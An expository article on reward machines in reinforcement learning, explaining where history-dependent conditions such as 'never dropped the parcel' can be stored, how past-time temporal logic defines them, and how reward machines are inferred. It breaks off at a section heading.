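# Encoding history-dependent conditions in the automaton or in the event detector

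## Reward machines, labeling functions and the two places for memory

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer specifies the task by writing the function that computes the reward. Many tasks depend on the past, so some part of the system has to record what happened earlier. For example, a delivery might count only if the courier never dropped the goods. In one common design, a labeling function, or event detector, outputs which statements are true at each step, and a small automaton called a reward machine uses this output to determine the reward. Either part can keep the record, and the choice affects what the agent can learn and how much damage a mistaken detection does.

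### A task that the present state cannot express

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to the move from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 received k steps from now has a present value of γ^k. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that neither the next state nor the reward depends on how the agent reached s.

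Suppose a robot must carry a parcel to a goal without ever dropping it, and must open a door before it gets there. The environment state records the robot's position, whether it is holding the parcel, and whether the door is currently open. The door closes by itself, and the robot can also reach the goal by a route around it. Now suppose two such robots are one step from the goal, each holding its parcel and with its door shut. Both opened the door, but one dropped its parcel a minute ago and picked it up again. They are in the same state and take the same final step, so r(s, a, s′) gives both the same reward, although only the robot that never dropped its parcel has done the task.

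A designer can sometimes leave the goal reward as it is and add a penalty for each drop, since the fall is visible at the step when it happens. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example where this cannot work, and it applies directly to the parcel. The robot chooses between a ledge and a ramp. On the ledge it is certain to drop the parcel once, and it reaches the goal one step later. On the ramp it also reaches the goal on the second step, without a drop, unless it slips. With probability p it slips into a spot it can never leave, where the parcel falls again at every step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each drop gives a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8.

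The ledge is then worth 0.8 − r. The ramp is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, where the 5 is the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … of an endless run of discounted penalties. The ramp is the right choice for any p below 1, because the ledge never delivers a parcel without dropping it. But the ramp has the higher value only if (1 − 5p)r > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. A larger penalty lowers the ramp's value more than the ledge's, because the sum of rewards includes a penalty for every drop in the endless run, even though the first drop already fails the task.

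Storing one bit removes the difficulty. If the system records that a drop has occurred and withholds the goal reward from then on, the ledge is worth 0 and the ramp is worth 0.8(1 − p), so the ramp is better for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues use the bit slightly differently, to penalize only the first bad event. They admit that their example is somewhat contrived, but report the same effect in large, natural state spaces.

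The limit applies to more than penalties. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one of their examples, the state is the agent's position on a grid and the task is "always move in the same direction". No Markov reward function makes the four policies that comply strictly better than all the others.

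### From hand-made variables to automata

The obvious fix is to add the missing history to the state. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. A variable recording whether there was a request is enough in that case. But they observed that finding a good set of extra variables generally takes "considerable cleverness", especially when the designer wants to keep the enlarged state space small. Storing the whole past is impractical because the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length, even though a condition like "the agent reached G at some time" needs only one bit. They therefore let the designer write the rewarded behavior as a formula about the past and used an algorithm to generate the extra state from it.

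Later work kept the idea but changed the language used to specify rewards. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, compiled formulas from a more expressive logic into automata of minimal size. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, had the designer write the automaton directly. They argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent, which can use it to learn faster.

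### How a reward machine works

A reward machine receives information about the environment state through a labeling function. The designer picks a few propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each time step. The labeling function returns the set of propositions that are true at that step, called the label. Three propositions give at most eight labels, however complex the environment is. The sequence of labels over an episode is called its trace.

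The labeling function's input varies between papers. In the 2018 paper, it is the state the agent has just reached. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) widened it to the whole step, L(s, a, s′). The wider form suits a proposition like "the parcel falls now", which concerns a change between states and may not be readable from either state alone.

The machine has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state. For each machine state u and each label there is exactly one next state, δ(u, label), and a reward for the move. For the parcel, three propositions are enough: `door_opens` and `drop`, each true only at the step when the event happens, and `at_goal`, true while the robot stands at the goal with the parcel in its grip. The machine has four states:

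- *waiting*: no drop so far, and the robot has not yet opened the door. A `drop` leads to *failed*. A `door_opens` without a `drop` leads to *ready*.
- *ready*: no drop so far, and the robot has opened the door. A `drop` leads to *failed*. An `at_goal` without a `drop` leads to *done* and pays 1.
- *failed* and *done*: the machine stays where it is and pays nothing more.

Any other label leaves the machine in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The words "without a `drop`" are needed because two propositions can be true at the same step, and the designer has to decide which one takes precedence. In the 2018 paper, the example machine for "bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration" gives the reward on arrival at the office, whatever else the label contains. The version in the later paper gives it only if the label does not include a broken decoration at that step.

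Here is an unlucky episode, with the machine starting in *waiting*:

| Step | What happens | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot walks up to the door | (empty) | waiting | 0 |
| 2 | It pushes the door open | `door_opens` | ready | 0 |
| 3 | It walks through and the door swings shut | (empty) | ready | 0 |
| 4 | It stumbles on the spot and the parcel falls | `drop` | failed | 0 |
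| 5 | It picks the parcel up | (empty) | failed | 0 |
| 6 | It steps onto the goal | `at_goal` | failed | 0 |

At each step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to its next state, the labeling function computes the label, and the machine then uses the label to output the reward and change state. Without steps 4 and 5, the machine would still have been in *ready* when `at_goal` arrived, and it would have output a reward of 1.

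Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a finite machine can separate histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. It can check for "no drop" or "at most three drops", but it cannot keep an unlimited count.

### Why the policy needs the machine's state

The environment is in the same state after step 3 and after step 5, with the agent in the same position, the parcel in hand and the door shut. Stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 1 after step 3 and 0 after step 5. An agent that receives only the environment state will be rewarded for the same move on some occasions and not on others, with nothing in its input to explain the difference.

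The problem is worse in the door example, because the best action also depends on the machine's state. Suppose the robot has gone around the door and now stands on that same spot without having opened it. The machine is still in *waiting*, so the robot should turn back. If the machine were in *ready*, the robot should step forward. A policy based only on the environment state cannot choose the right action in both cases.

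The remedy is to base the policy on the product state, the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. Taking action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, δ(u, L(s, a, s′))), and over these pairs the reward is Markov again. Standard learning algorithms then apply without changes. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate q of the future reward for every state and action, and here it keeps one for every s, u and a, moving q(s, u, a) after each step toward

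reward + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′).

The price is a larger state space, though only by a factor of the number of machine states, which for the parcel is four.

*Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) tests what happens when the policy for a simulated four-legged robot cannot observe the machine state. In a trot, the robot lifts one diagonal pair of legs and then the other. When all four feet are on the ground, the pair to lift next depends on which pair was last in the air, and a two-state reward machine stores this. The paper compares an agent that received the machine state with three that trained on the same reward without it. One had only the current state, one had the last three states, and one had the current state plus a list of which feet were in the air. Across three gaits, with five training runs each, the agent with the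 machine state collected reward faster, except in one gait, where the agent with the list of feet did about as well. Since the reward was the same for all four, the difference comes from what the policy could observe. A few recent observations are a common substitute for memory, but here the last three states did not make up for the missing machine state.

A more recent result points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once and found that it struggled when it received the machine's rewards without a description of the machine's current state. That description also told the agent which task it was working on, so the experiment does not isolate the value of memory.

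### Two encodings of "never dropped"

In the parcel machine above, the detector reports a momentary event, `drop`, and the automaton stores the fact that it happened. A designer could also ask the detector for the finished condition: a proposition `never_dropped`, true from the start of the episode until the first drop and false ever after. The automaton then needs no *failed* state. It moves from *waiting* to *ready* when the door opens, and from *ready* to *done* when `at_goal` and `never_dropped` are true together. The two encodings turn the same unlucky episode into different traces:

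| Step | Detector reports the event | Detector reports the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | `never_dropped` |
| 2 | `door_opens` | `never_dropped`, `door_opens` |
| 3 | (empty) | `never_dropped` |
| 4 | `drop` | (empty) |
| 5 | (empty) | (empty) |
| 6 | `at_goal` | `at_goal` |

Both machines give the same total reward, which is zero for this episode. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires any labeling function to produce a trace that preserves enough of the history to determine the reward, and both traces do. But their labels have different meanings. At step 5, an empty label under the event encoding means that nothing noteworthy is happening, and the machine's state is needed to tell that the delivery has already failed. Under the condition encoding, the empty label is enough to show the failure. The designer has the same choice for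 the door, between the event `door_opens` and the condition `door_was_opened`, and can encode the door one way and the parcel the other.

The coffee reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues use the event encoding, and so does some of the newest work. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward machine from a task description, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, as the labeling function. The vision-language model processes one image at a time, and the automaton keeps the history. Their reason for this division is that, given a sequence of images, vision-language models tend to score later images higher merely because they come later.

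The condition encoding treats `never_dropped` as a proposition, but a labeling function of the form L(s, a, s′) cannot compute it. In the final step onto the goal, the environment state before the step, the action and the state after it are the same in the unlucky episode as in an episode without the stumble, so the function must return the same label both times. Yet `never_dropped` has to be false in the unlucky episode and true in the other. Either the environment state has to carry an extra bit that records the drop, or the detector has to keep that bit itself, in which case it is no longer a function of the current step alone.

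## Testing whether a condition needs memory

Before making a condition into a proposition, a designer can check whether the labeling function can compute it by looking for two histories that end in the same observation but differ in whether the condition is true. "Observation" here means whatever the labeling function receives at a step, which may be the environment state, a camera image or the whole step (s, a, s′). If such a pair exists, the labeling function returns the same answer for both histories and is wrong about one of them, so the information that distinguishes them has to be stored elsewhere. For "never dropped", the histories of the two robots one step from the goal are such a pair, because only one robot had dropped its parcel. If no such pair exists, each observation determines the answer, and a lookup table could compute the condition without memory.

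Only histories that can occur count, so the result depends on how the environment works and what the detector receives, as well as on the wording of the condition.

### Six conditions from the parcel task

Suppose the observation is the parcel robot's environment state, and every episode starts with the parcel in the robot's grip and the self-closing door shut. Some of the conditions below are momentary events, like `drop`, and the others are lasting conditions, which stay true while a situation persists.

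| Condition | Kind | Two histories that end in the same state | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| "door is open" | lasting | none | nothing |
| "door opens now" | momentary | the door opened at this step; it opened a step ago and is still open | whether the door was open one step ago |
| "door was opened earlier" | lasting | the door opened and swung shut; the robot went around it | one bit, set when the door opens |
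| "parcel is held" | lasting | none | nothing |
| "parcel was never dropped" | lasting | the robot dropped the parcel and picked it up; it held on throughout | one bit, set by a drop |
| "parcel has not been dropped since it was last picked up" | lasting | none, if the parcel can leave the grip only by falling; otherwise, the parcel fell, or the robot put it down | nothing, or one bit that a drop sets and a pickup clears |

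The last condition mentions two past events, but it needs no memory if the parcel can leave the grip only by falling. The condition is true whenever the robot is holding the parcel, because any earlier drop came before the latest pickup. It is false whenever the grip is empty, so it is equivalent to "parcel is held". If the robot can also put the parcel down on purpose, the condition does need memory, because an empty grip could mean that the parcel was dropped or that it was put down.

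A condition can depend on events far in the past without requiring the system to store much. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) defines two measures of how far back a dependency reaches. Reward memory length is the distance from the current expected reward to the most distant observation it depends on, and transition memory length is the same distance for the next observation. An optimal policy never has to look back further than the larger of the two. "Door opens now" reaches back one step. "Never dropped" reaches back to the start of the episode, so a list of the last k observations is not enough for any fixed k, because the robot may have dropped the parcel and picked it up again before the list begins. The system can still track this condition with one bit that records whether the robot has ever dropped the parcel.

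### Events that need the previous state

An image of an open door does not show whether the door has just opened, so a detector that receives only the latest state has to store something about the previous one to detect the opening.

Industrial controllers have a standard component for this. ABB's *R TRIG* is a small program that detects when a signal changes from false to true. It has an input CLK, an output Q and one stored bit M, and it runs two lines at every call:

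Q := CLK AND NOT M
M := CLK

The output is true when the signal is true now and was false at the previous call. If the signal is "door is open" and its values are false, true, true, false, true, then the output is false, true, false, false, true. M starts as false, so if the door is already open at the first call, the program reports an opening that never happened. Setting M to the door's starting position prevents this error.

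A labeling function of the form L(s, a, s′) does not need M, because s already contains the previous position of the door. It does not need M for `drop` either, which is true if the robot held the parcel in s, does not hold it in s′, and did not choose to put it down. The function includes a so that it can check this last condition.

Some propositions look like events but are lasting conditions. In the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent picks up coffee by stepping on a marked cell, and the coffee proposition is true whenever the agent is at that cell. If the agent stays there for two steps, the proposition is true twice. This is harmless in their coffee task because a second coffee changes nothing, but a machine that counted pickups would count two instead of one.

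### Marks left by past events

Some history-dependent conditions need no added memory because the current state shows whether they hold. For example, if the door cannot close once it is open, "door was opened earlier" is true in exactly the states where the door is open, so the labeling function can compute it from the current state. The same is true of "vase was broken earlier" if nobody repairs the vase or removes the pieces.

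Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if the agent can receive it only after receiving some other particular observation. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded page, she knows that she saw it unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing information about the next observation.

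This definition covers only half of what a labeling function needs. Broken pieces on the floor guarantee that the vase broke, but for "the vase never broke", a clean floor must also guarantee that it didn't. If the robot can sweep up the pieces and put out a new vase, the floor can be clean whether or not the vase broke. The door has the opposite problem if some episodes start with it already open, because an open door then no longer shows that anyone opened it.

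Marks can also fade. In one experiment by Martin and colleagues, the agent left a visible trail on a grid, and the trail gradually faded into the background. They tested whether a smaller learner with the trail could do as well as a larger learner without it, and found a statistically significant effect at one of five sizes. A fading trail can show that the agent was in a cell recently, but once it has faded, a cell visited long ago looks like one the agent never entered.

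The designer can also remove the need for memory by ending the episode as soon as the condition is violated. In the coffee example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward, so "no decoration is broken" is true for as long as the episode runs. Ending the parcel episode at the first drop would do the same for "never dropped". However, the robot would then get no experience of what to do after a drop, which matters if the parcel still needs to be picked up.

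### Doors that close and scenes partly out of view

A small change to the environment can reverse these answers. MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds from the Farama Foundation, encodes each door as open, closed or locked, and one action, called toggle, both opens and closes it. A closed door may never have been opened, or the agent may have opened it and shut it again, so "door was opened earlier" needs a stored bit. The bit is unnecessary if the door starts locked, unlocking it also opens it, and shutting it does not lock it again, because the door can then be closed only if it was opened earlier.

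The MiniGrid agent also sees only a 7 × 7 patch of cells. When the door is outside the patch, even "door is open" fails the test, because the image is the same whether the agent left the door open or shut. Even memory may not be enough. If the door can swing shut while the agent is elsewhere, two episodes can produce the same images from beginning to end and still differ in whether the door is open now. No automaton or stored bit can tell these episodes apart, because the input is identical in both. The designer needs another sensor or has to accept a guess.

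An agent that observes only part of the state may also need to remember conditions that are not part of the reward. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that observes only which of four areas it is in. It must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. Sitting gives a reward of 1 only after a visit to the toilet, so a reward machine with two states predicts every reward correctly. But moving up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room only if it has the key, and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. The two-state machine does not record the key, so the agent cannot tell which will happen. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second automaton that predicts the next observation. Under partial observation, a designer has to apply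 the test to the effects of actions as well as to the conditions in the task description.

### Inferring missing history from rewards

The test so far assumes a designer who knows the task and can think of the two histories. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) automates the search when the reward function is unknown and there are no propositions or labeling function. It looks for a reward conflict, which is two recorded steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. For example, the final step onto the goal is a conflict if its reward is 1 in one episode and 0 in another.

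When a conflict appears, an optimization program assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every recorded step. All episodes must start in the same machine state, and each later step must start in the machine state where the previous one ended. If the same environment step occurs twice from the same machine state, it must lead to the same next machine state and give the same reward both times. The program starts with two machine states and adds another each time no assignment works. Among the assignments that work, it chooses one with the fewest distinct steps that change the machine state. A Q-learning agent then trains with the inferred machine until it meets a new conflict, and the process repeats.

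Hyde and Santos tested this on four tasks in the office gridworld, with ten trials each. The agent learned to perform optimally in all four. The averages were roughly as follows:

| Task | Machine states found | Episodes stored | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Mail to the office | 2 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 s |
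| Patrol of four rooms in order | 4 | 44 | 12,000 s |

In the third task, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order. The agent sometimes settled on one order and never learned about the other, so some trials ended with a smaller machine than the true one.

A second experiment compared rewards given at each stage with a single reward at the end. In a task of cooking, eating and leaving, the agent could cook once or twice, and the later rewards depended on that choice. With a reward at each stage, the method needed about 6 stored episodes and 4.4 seconds of solving time. When the agent received the whole sum at the end, the method needed about 22 episodes and 1,103 seconds. With washing up added, the staged version took about 154 seconds, while the version with a single final reward reached no stable solution within 100,000 seconds. Staged rewards help because an early conflict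 can help to explain a later one, whereas a single final reward produces no early conflicts. This matters for the parcel example, where the only reward comes at the goal.

The inferred machine's state may record something other than what the designer intended. In the unlucky parcel episode, the fall and the pickup are both steps that never occur in a clean delivery. Either could be the step that changes the machine state, and both choices predict the rewards correctly because a dropped parcel must be picked up before it can be delivered. A reviewer who reads the resulting state as "dropped" could therefore be wrong about the step between the fall and the pickup.

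A lack of conflicts also doesn't show that a task needs no memory. In the coffee task, the shortest path to the office passes the coffee, so an agent that follows it always arrives with coffee and never sees the reward for arriving without it. Hyde and Santos had to double the rate of random actions, from 10% to 20%, before the first conflict appeared. In a separate comparison on this task, a network without memory did as well as the networks with memory. The method can also give false alarms. It assumes discrete states and rewards without randomness, and a noisy reward or a hidden part of the present state, such as whether the robot is holding the parcel, would produce conflicts that don't come from history.

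Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, apply the same idea to an expert's behavior, without access to rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. On a 4 × 4 grid where a robot repeatedly picks up and delivers an item, histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the machine and the labeling function, apart from the names of the states and labels. But the method assumes the expert's action probabilities are known for every such history, which is much more than a few demonstrations would provide.

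Collecting more ordinary data may not show whether a condition needs memory. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove this in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* with a maze in which the agent can wait or run. In one model, the maze records the first cue, left or right, and reveals it when the agent runs. In the other, the maze keeps no record, and running gives a random cue. An agent that always waits reaches each of the first model's two cue-recording states with probability 1/2, but its data fit both models equally well however long it continues. Their algorithm takes two candidate models and the policy that collected the data, and determines whether the data could ever distinguish the models. When the models can be distinguished, it returns a situation and an action that would do so.

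To test whether the parcel condition needs memory, the robot can drop the parcel, pick it up again and carry it to the goal with the door already opened. A robot that abandons every dropped parcel never does this, so we cannot tell from its records whether the reward depends on "never dropped" or only on "parcel is held".

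## Building the condition from events with past-time operators

Once a designer knows that a condition needs memory, they must define it in terms of the events that the detector reports. Ordinary phrases are too ambiguous for this. "Only after the door was opened" does not specify whether the door may open at the same step as the arrival, and "not dropped" does not specify whether a drop still counts once the robot has picked the parcel up again. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, has four operators that refer to the past and remove such ambiguities. Each operator's value can be kept up to date with one stored bit, so a formula written with these operators also determines what to store.

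### Yesterday, once, historically and since

*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) defines the operators over finite traces. Here, p and q are propositions or longer formulas, and step numbers start at 1.

- `Y p` ("yesterday") is true if p was true one step ago. Step 1 has no predecessor, so `Y p` is false there.
- `O p` ("once") is true if p is true now or was true at any earlier step.
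- `H p` ("historically") is true if p is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- `p S q` ("p since q") is true if q is true now or was true at some earlier step, and p has been true at every step after that one. At the step of q itself, p may be false.

The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Y and S are enough to define O and H, since `O p` is the same as `true S p` and `H p` is the same as `¬O ¬p`. The resulting language is pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL). A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the trace's last step, so a program can evaluate it at any moment of an episode from the steps so far.

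Bacchus and colleagues pointed out that `Y p` and `Y ¬p` are both false at the first step. A designer who wants "no drop one step ago" to be true there therefore has to write `¬Y drop` rather than `Y ¬drop`.

### Five conditions on the parcel and the door

Suppose the detector reports two more events besides `door_opens` and `drop`, which are defined as before. `pickup` is true at the step where the robot picks up the parcel, and `enter` is true at the step where the robot moves into the goal area, with or without the parcel.

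| Formula | True when | How the value can change |
|---|---|---|
| `H ¬drop` | there has been no drop, now or earlier | true until the first drop, then false for good |
| `O door_opens` | the door opens now or opened earlier | false until the first opening, then true for good |
| `Y O door_opens` | the door opened at an earlier step | as above, but one step later |
| `¬drop S pickup` | the robot has picked the parcel up and not dropped it since | back and forth |
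| `H(enter → O door_opens)` | at every entry so far, the door had opened by then | true until the first entry without an opening, then false for good |

`O door_opens` and `Y O door_opens` differ only at the step of the first opening. This matters if a time step is long enough for the robot to open the door and arrive within it. Both readings are common. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) translates the standard patterns of two specification languages into past-time formulas. The "precedence" pattern of DECLARE, a language for business processes, becomes `H(b → O a)`, which allows a and b at the same step. The "sometime-before" pattern of PDDL3, a language for planning problems, becomes `H(b → Y O a)`, which requires a at an earlier step than b.

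The last formula in the table, `H(enter → O door_opens)`, concerns the order of events, while `O door_opens` concerns only whether the door has opened by now. Suppose the robot goes around the door, enters the goal area and then opens the door from the inside. At the end `O door_opens` is true, but the order formula has been false since the entry. If the robot stays outside and the door never opens, `O door_opens` is false, but the order formula is true because there was no entry to check. A designer who also wants the door opened therefore has to add `O door_opens`.

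A single opening also covers every later entry. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) shows how to require a new event each time, using the example of a passenger who must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. For the door, the pattern is `H(enter → Y(¬enter S door_opens))`. At each entry, the door must have opened at an earlier step, with no other entry between that step and this one.

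"Since" can give the wrong result in two cases. First, `¬drop S pickup` is false until the first pickup, but the parcel episode starts with the parcel already in the robot's grip. The "weak since" that Havelund and Roşu (2002) include in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* fixes this because it is also true if q has never happened and p has held all along. For the parcel, this is `(¬drop S pickup) ∨ H ¬drop`. Second, a step's label may contain both `pickup` and `drop`, for instance if the robot lifted the parcel and immediately dropped it. The formula is then true, because `p S q` doesn't require p at the step where q happens. If the designer wants the condition to be false at that step, they can use `¬drop S (pickup ∧ ¬drop)`.

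### Keeping the values up to date

A program does not have to reread the trace to evaluate these formulas. The value now depends on the current label and on values from one step ago:

- `Y p` is true now if p was true one step ago.
- `O p` is true now if p is true now or `O p` was true one step ago.
- `H p` is true now if p is true now and `H p` was true one step ago.
- `p S q` is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and `p S q` was true one step ago.

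Before the first step, the stored values for Y, O and S are false and the one for H is true. Weak since follows the same rule as S but starts as true.

The unlucky episode from the beginning gives the following values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The label at step 5 now contains `pickup`, and the one at step 6 contains `enter` as well as `at_goal`.

| Step | Label | `H ¬drop` | `O door_opens` | `Y O door_opens` | `¬drop S pickup` | Weak since |
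|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | `door_opens` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | `drop` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | `pickup` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | `at_goal`, `enter` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 4, `¬drop` is false, so `H ¬drop` becomes false, and no later label can make it true again because the rule requires the previous value to be true. Weak since also becomes false at step 4, but the pickup at step 5 makes it true again. Plain since is false at steps 1 to 3, although the robot is holding the parcel. `H(enter → O door_opens)` is true at all six steps because the only entry comes after the door opens.

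For a nested formula, the program evaluates the inner parts first, then uses their current values in the outer rule. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti prove by induction on trace length and formula structure that this always gives the same answer as rereading the whole trace. Their method stores at most one bit for each subformula built with Y or S. `Y O door_opens` needs no bit beyond the one for `O door_opens`, because that bit, before the program updates it, is the value of `Y O door_opens`.

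The same paper gives a shortcut for H, `H p = p ∧ Y(H p)`, that fails if implemented as written. Every Y formula is false at step 1, so the shortcut makes `H p` false there and at every later step. The paper's construction is unaffected because its storage rules cover only Y and S, and H is an abbreviation. Bonassi and colleagues omit the shortcut.

Havelund and Roşu had already used these rules to check running software. Their generator turns a formula into a monitoring program with two arrays of bits, which hold the values of all subformulas at the previous step and the current one. At each step, the program fills the second array from the innermost subformulas outward, reports a violation if the whole formula is false, and copies the second array over the first. Its running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula, and its memory use does not grow with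 the trace. Their example formula has nine subformulas, but the program needs to keep only three bits from one step to the next, one for each temporal operator.

For the parcel, such a program is three lines long:

```
dropped := dropped OR drop
opened  := opened OR door_opens
success := at_goal AND opened AND NOT dropped
```

The order of the lines affects the result. As written, the program computes `at_goal ∧ H ¬drop ∧ O door_opens`. If the third line came before the second, the program would read `opened` before updating it, and the condition on the door would become `Y O door_opens`. When a formula and a program disagree by one step, line order is the first thing to check, although the timing of the labels can also cause this.

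Unlike the definition above, Havelund and Roşu's logic gives "previously p" at step 1 the same value as p at step 1, as if nothing had changed before monitoring began. They argue that a monitor can start at any moment, so this is the best guess about the unseen past. The choice matters when a designer derives an event from a lasting condition, as in `door_is_open ∧ ¬Y door_is_open` for "the door opens now". If the door is already open at step 1, the formula is false under Havelund and Roşu's definition but true under the usual one, so the usual one detects an opening that never happened. ABB's edge detector gives the same false detection when its stored bit starts as false.

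### The regression construction of 1996

An agent needs the history in the state that its policy uses, so a monitor alone is not enough. Bacchus and colleagues generate this extra state with an algorithm that relies on regression. Given a formula and the current environment state, regression returns what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now.

Regression applies the same equations as the update rules, but backward. At step 6 of the unlucky episode, `at_goal` is true and there is no drop or opening, so the reward formula `at_goal ∧ H ¬drop ∧ O door_opens` is true only if `H ¬drop ∧ O door_opens` was true at step 5. Regressing through step 5 leaves this requirement unchanged. At step 4 there is a drop, so `H ¬drop` regresses to "false", and nothing that happened before step 4 can make the reward formula true at step 6.

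The algorithm has three phases. The first collects, for each environment state, the past-time formulas that could matter to a present or future reward. Taking every subformula of every reward formula is always sufficient. The second phase starts from the possible initial states, works out which of the collected formulas are true in each, and labels the state with the result. It then follows the possible transitions and adds a labeled state whenever it reaches a new combination of state and label, so the model contains only combinations that can occur. The third phase, which is optional, merges labeled states whose differences do not affect rewards, much as standard algorithms minimize a finite automaton.

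The worked example gives a reward when Q is true and P was true two steps earlier, written `Q ∧ Y Y P`. With only these two propositions, there are four environment states. In every state the model must store whether P was true one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. In the two states where Q is true, it must also store whether P was true two steps ago, because the present reward depends on it. That makes two versions of each state where Q is false and four of each state where Q is true, or 12 in all.

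If the reward formulas have total length L, each environment state gets at most 2^L labels. Some formulas need exponentially many. For example, to give a reward whenever P was true exactly n steps ago, the model must store the whole pattern of P over the last n steps, and there are 2^n such patterns.

Bacchus and colleagues also showed that "reward the goal G" has several meanings. The formula `G` gives reward at every step where G is true, so an agent can get reward repeatedly by staying there. `G ∧ ¬Y O G` gives reward only the first time G is true, and `O G` gives reward at every step from that time on. The parcel formula has the same ambiguity, since it is true at every step the robot spends at the goal after a clean delivery. If φ is the parcel formula, `φ ∧ ¬Y O φ` gives reward only once.

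### The parcel automaton

The two bits `dropped` and `opened` have four combinations. If a drop is final, the two combinations with `dropped` set can merge, because after a drop no sequence of later labels leads to a reward, whether or not the door has opened. The other two have to stay separate because, with no drop so far, the label `at_goal` gives a reward only if the door has opened. This leaves three working states, plus an accepting state, *done*, which ensures that the reward comes only once.

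| State | `dropped`, `opened` | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *waiting* | 0, 0 | contains `drop` | *failed* | 0 |
| | | `door_opens`, without `drop` or `at_goal` | *ready* | 0 |
| | | `door_opens` and `at_goal`, without `drop` | *done* | 1 |
| *ready* | 0, 1 | contains `drop` | *failed* | 0 |
| | | `at_goal`, without `drop` | *done* | 1 |
| *failed* | 1, 0 or 1, 1 | any | *failed* | 0 |
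| *done* | | any | *done* | 0 |

Any label not listed leaves the state unchanged. This is the reward machine from the beginning with one addition. In the earlier machine, a label with both `door_opens` and `at_goal` led from *waiting* to *ready* and gave no reward, so that machine implements `Y O door_opens`, while this one implements `O door_opens`. This case is easy to overlook when drawing the automaton by hand, but the formula determines how to handle it.

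Whether the two failed combinations can be merged depends on the reward. If the designer later adds a small reward for bringing a dropped parcel to the goal through the opened door, the combinations lead to different rewards and the automaton must keep them separate.

### A version that forgives a drop

Now suppose that a drop only matters until the robot picks the parcel up again. The formula becomes

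`enter ∧ ((¬drop S pickup) ∨ H ¬drop) ∧ O door_opens`.

It uses `enter` because `at_goal` already requires the parcel to be in the robot's grip, which would make the part about drops redundant.

With `enter`, the automaton has four working states, one for each combination of "parcel secure or down" and "door opened or not". A `drop` changes "secure" to "down", and a `pickup` changes it back. The two states with the parcel down can't merge this time, because `pickup` followed by `enter` gives a reward from one but not the other. The accepting state brings the total to five, one more than when a drop is final.

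The unlucky episode now succeeds. The opening at step 2 leads to "secure, opened", the drop at step 4 to "down, opened", and the pickup at step 5 back to "secure, opened", so the entry at step 6 gives a reward of 1. The agent can now also learn to pick the parcel up after a drop. In *failed*, every action has value zero, so the agent has no reason to pick it up, but in "down, opened" the pickup leads to a reward.

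### Many events in any order

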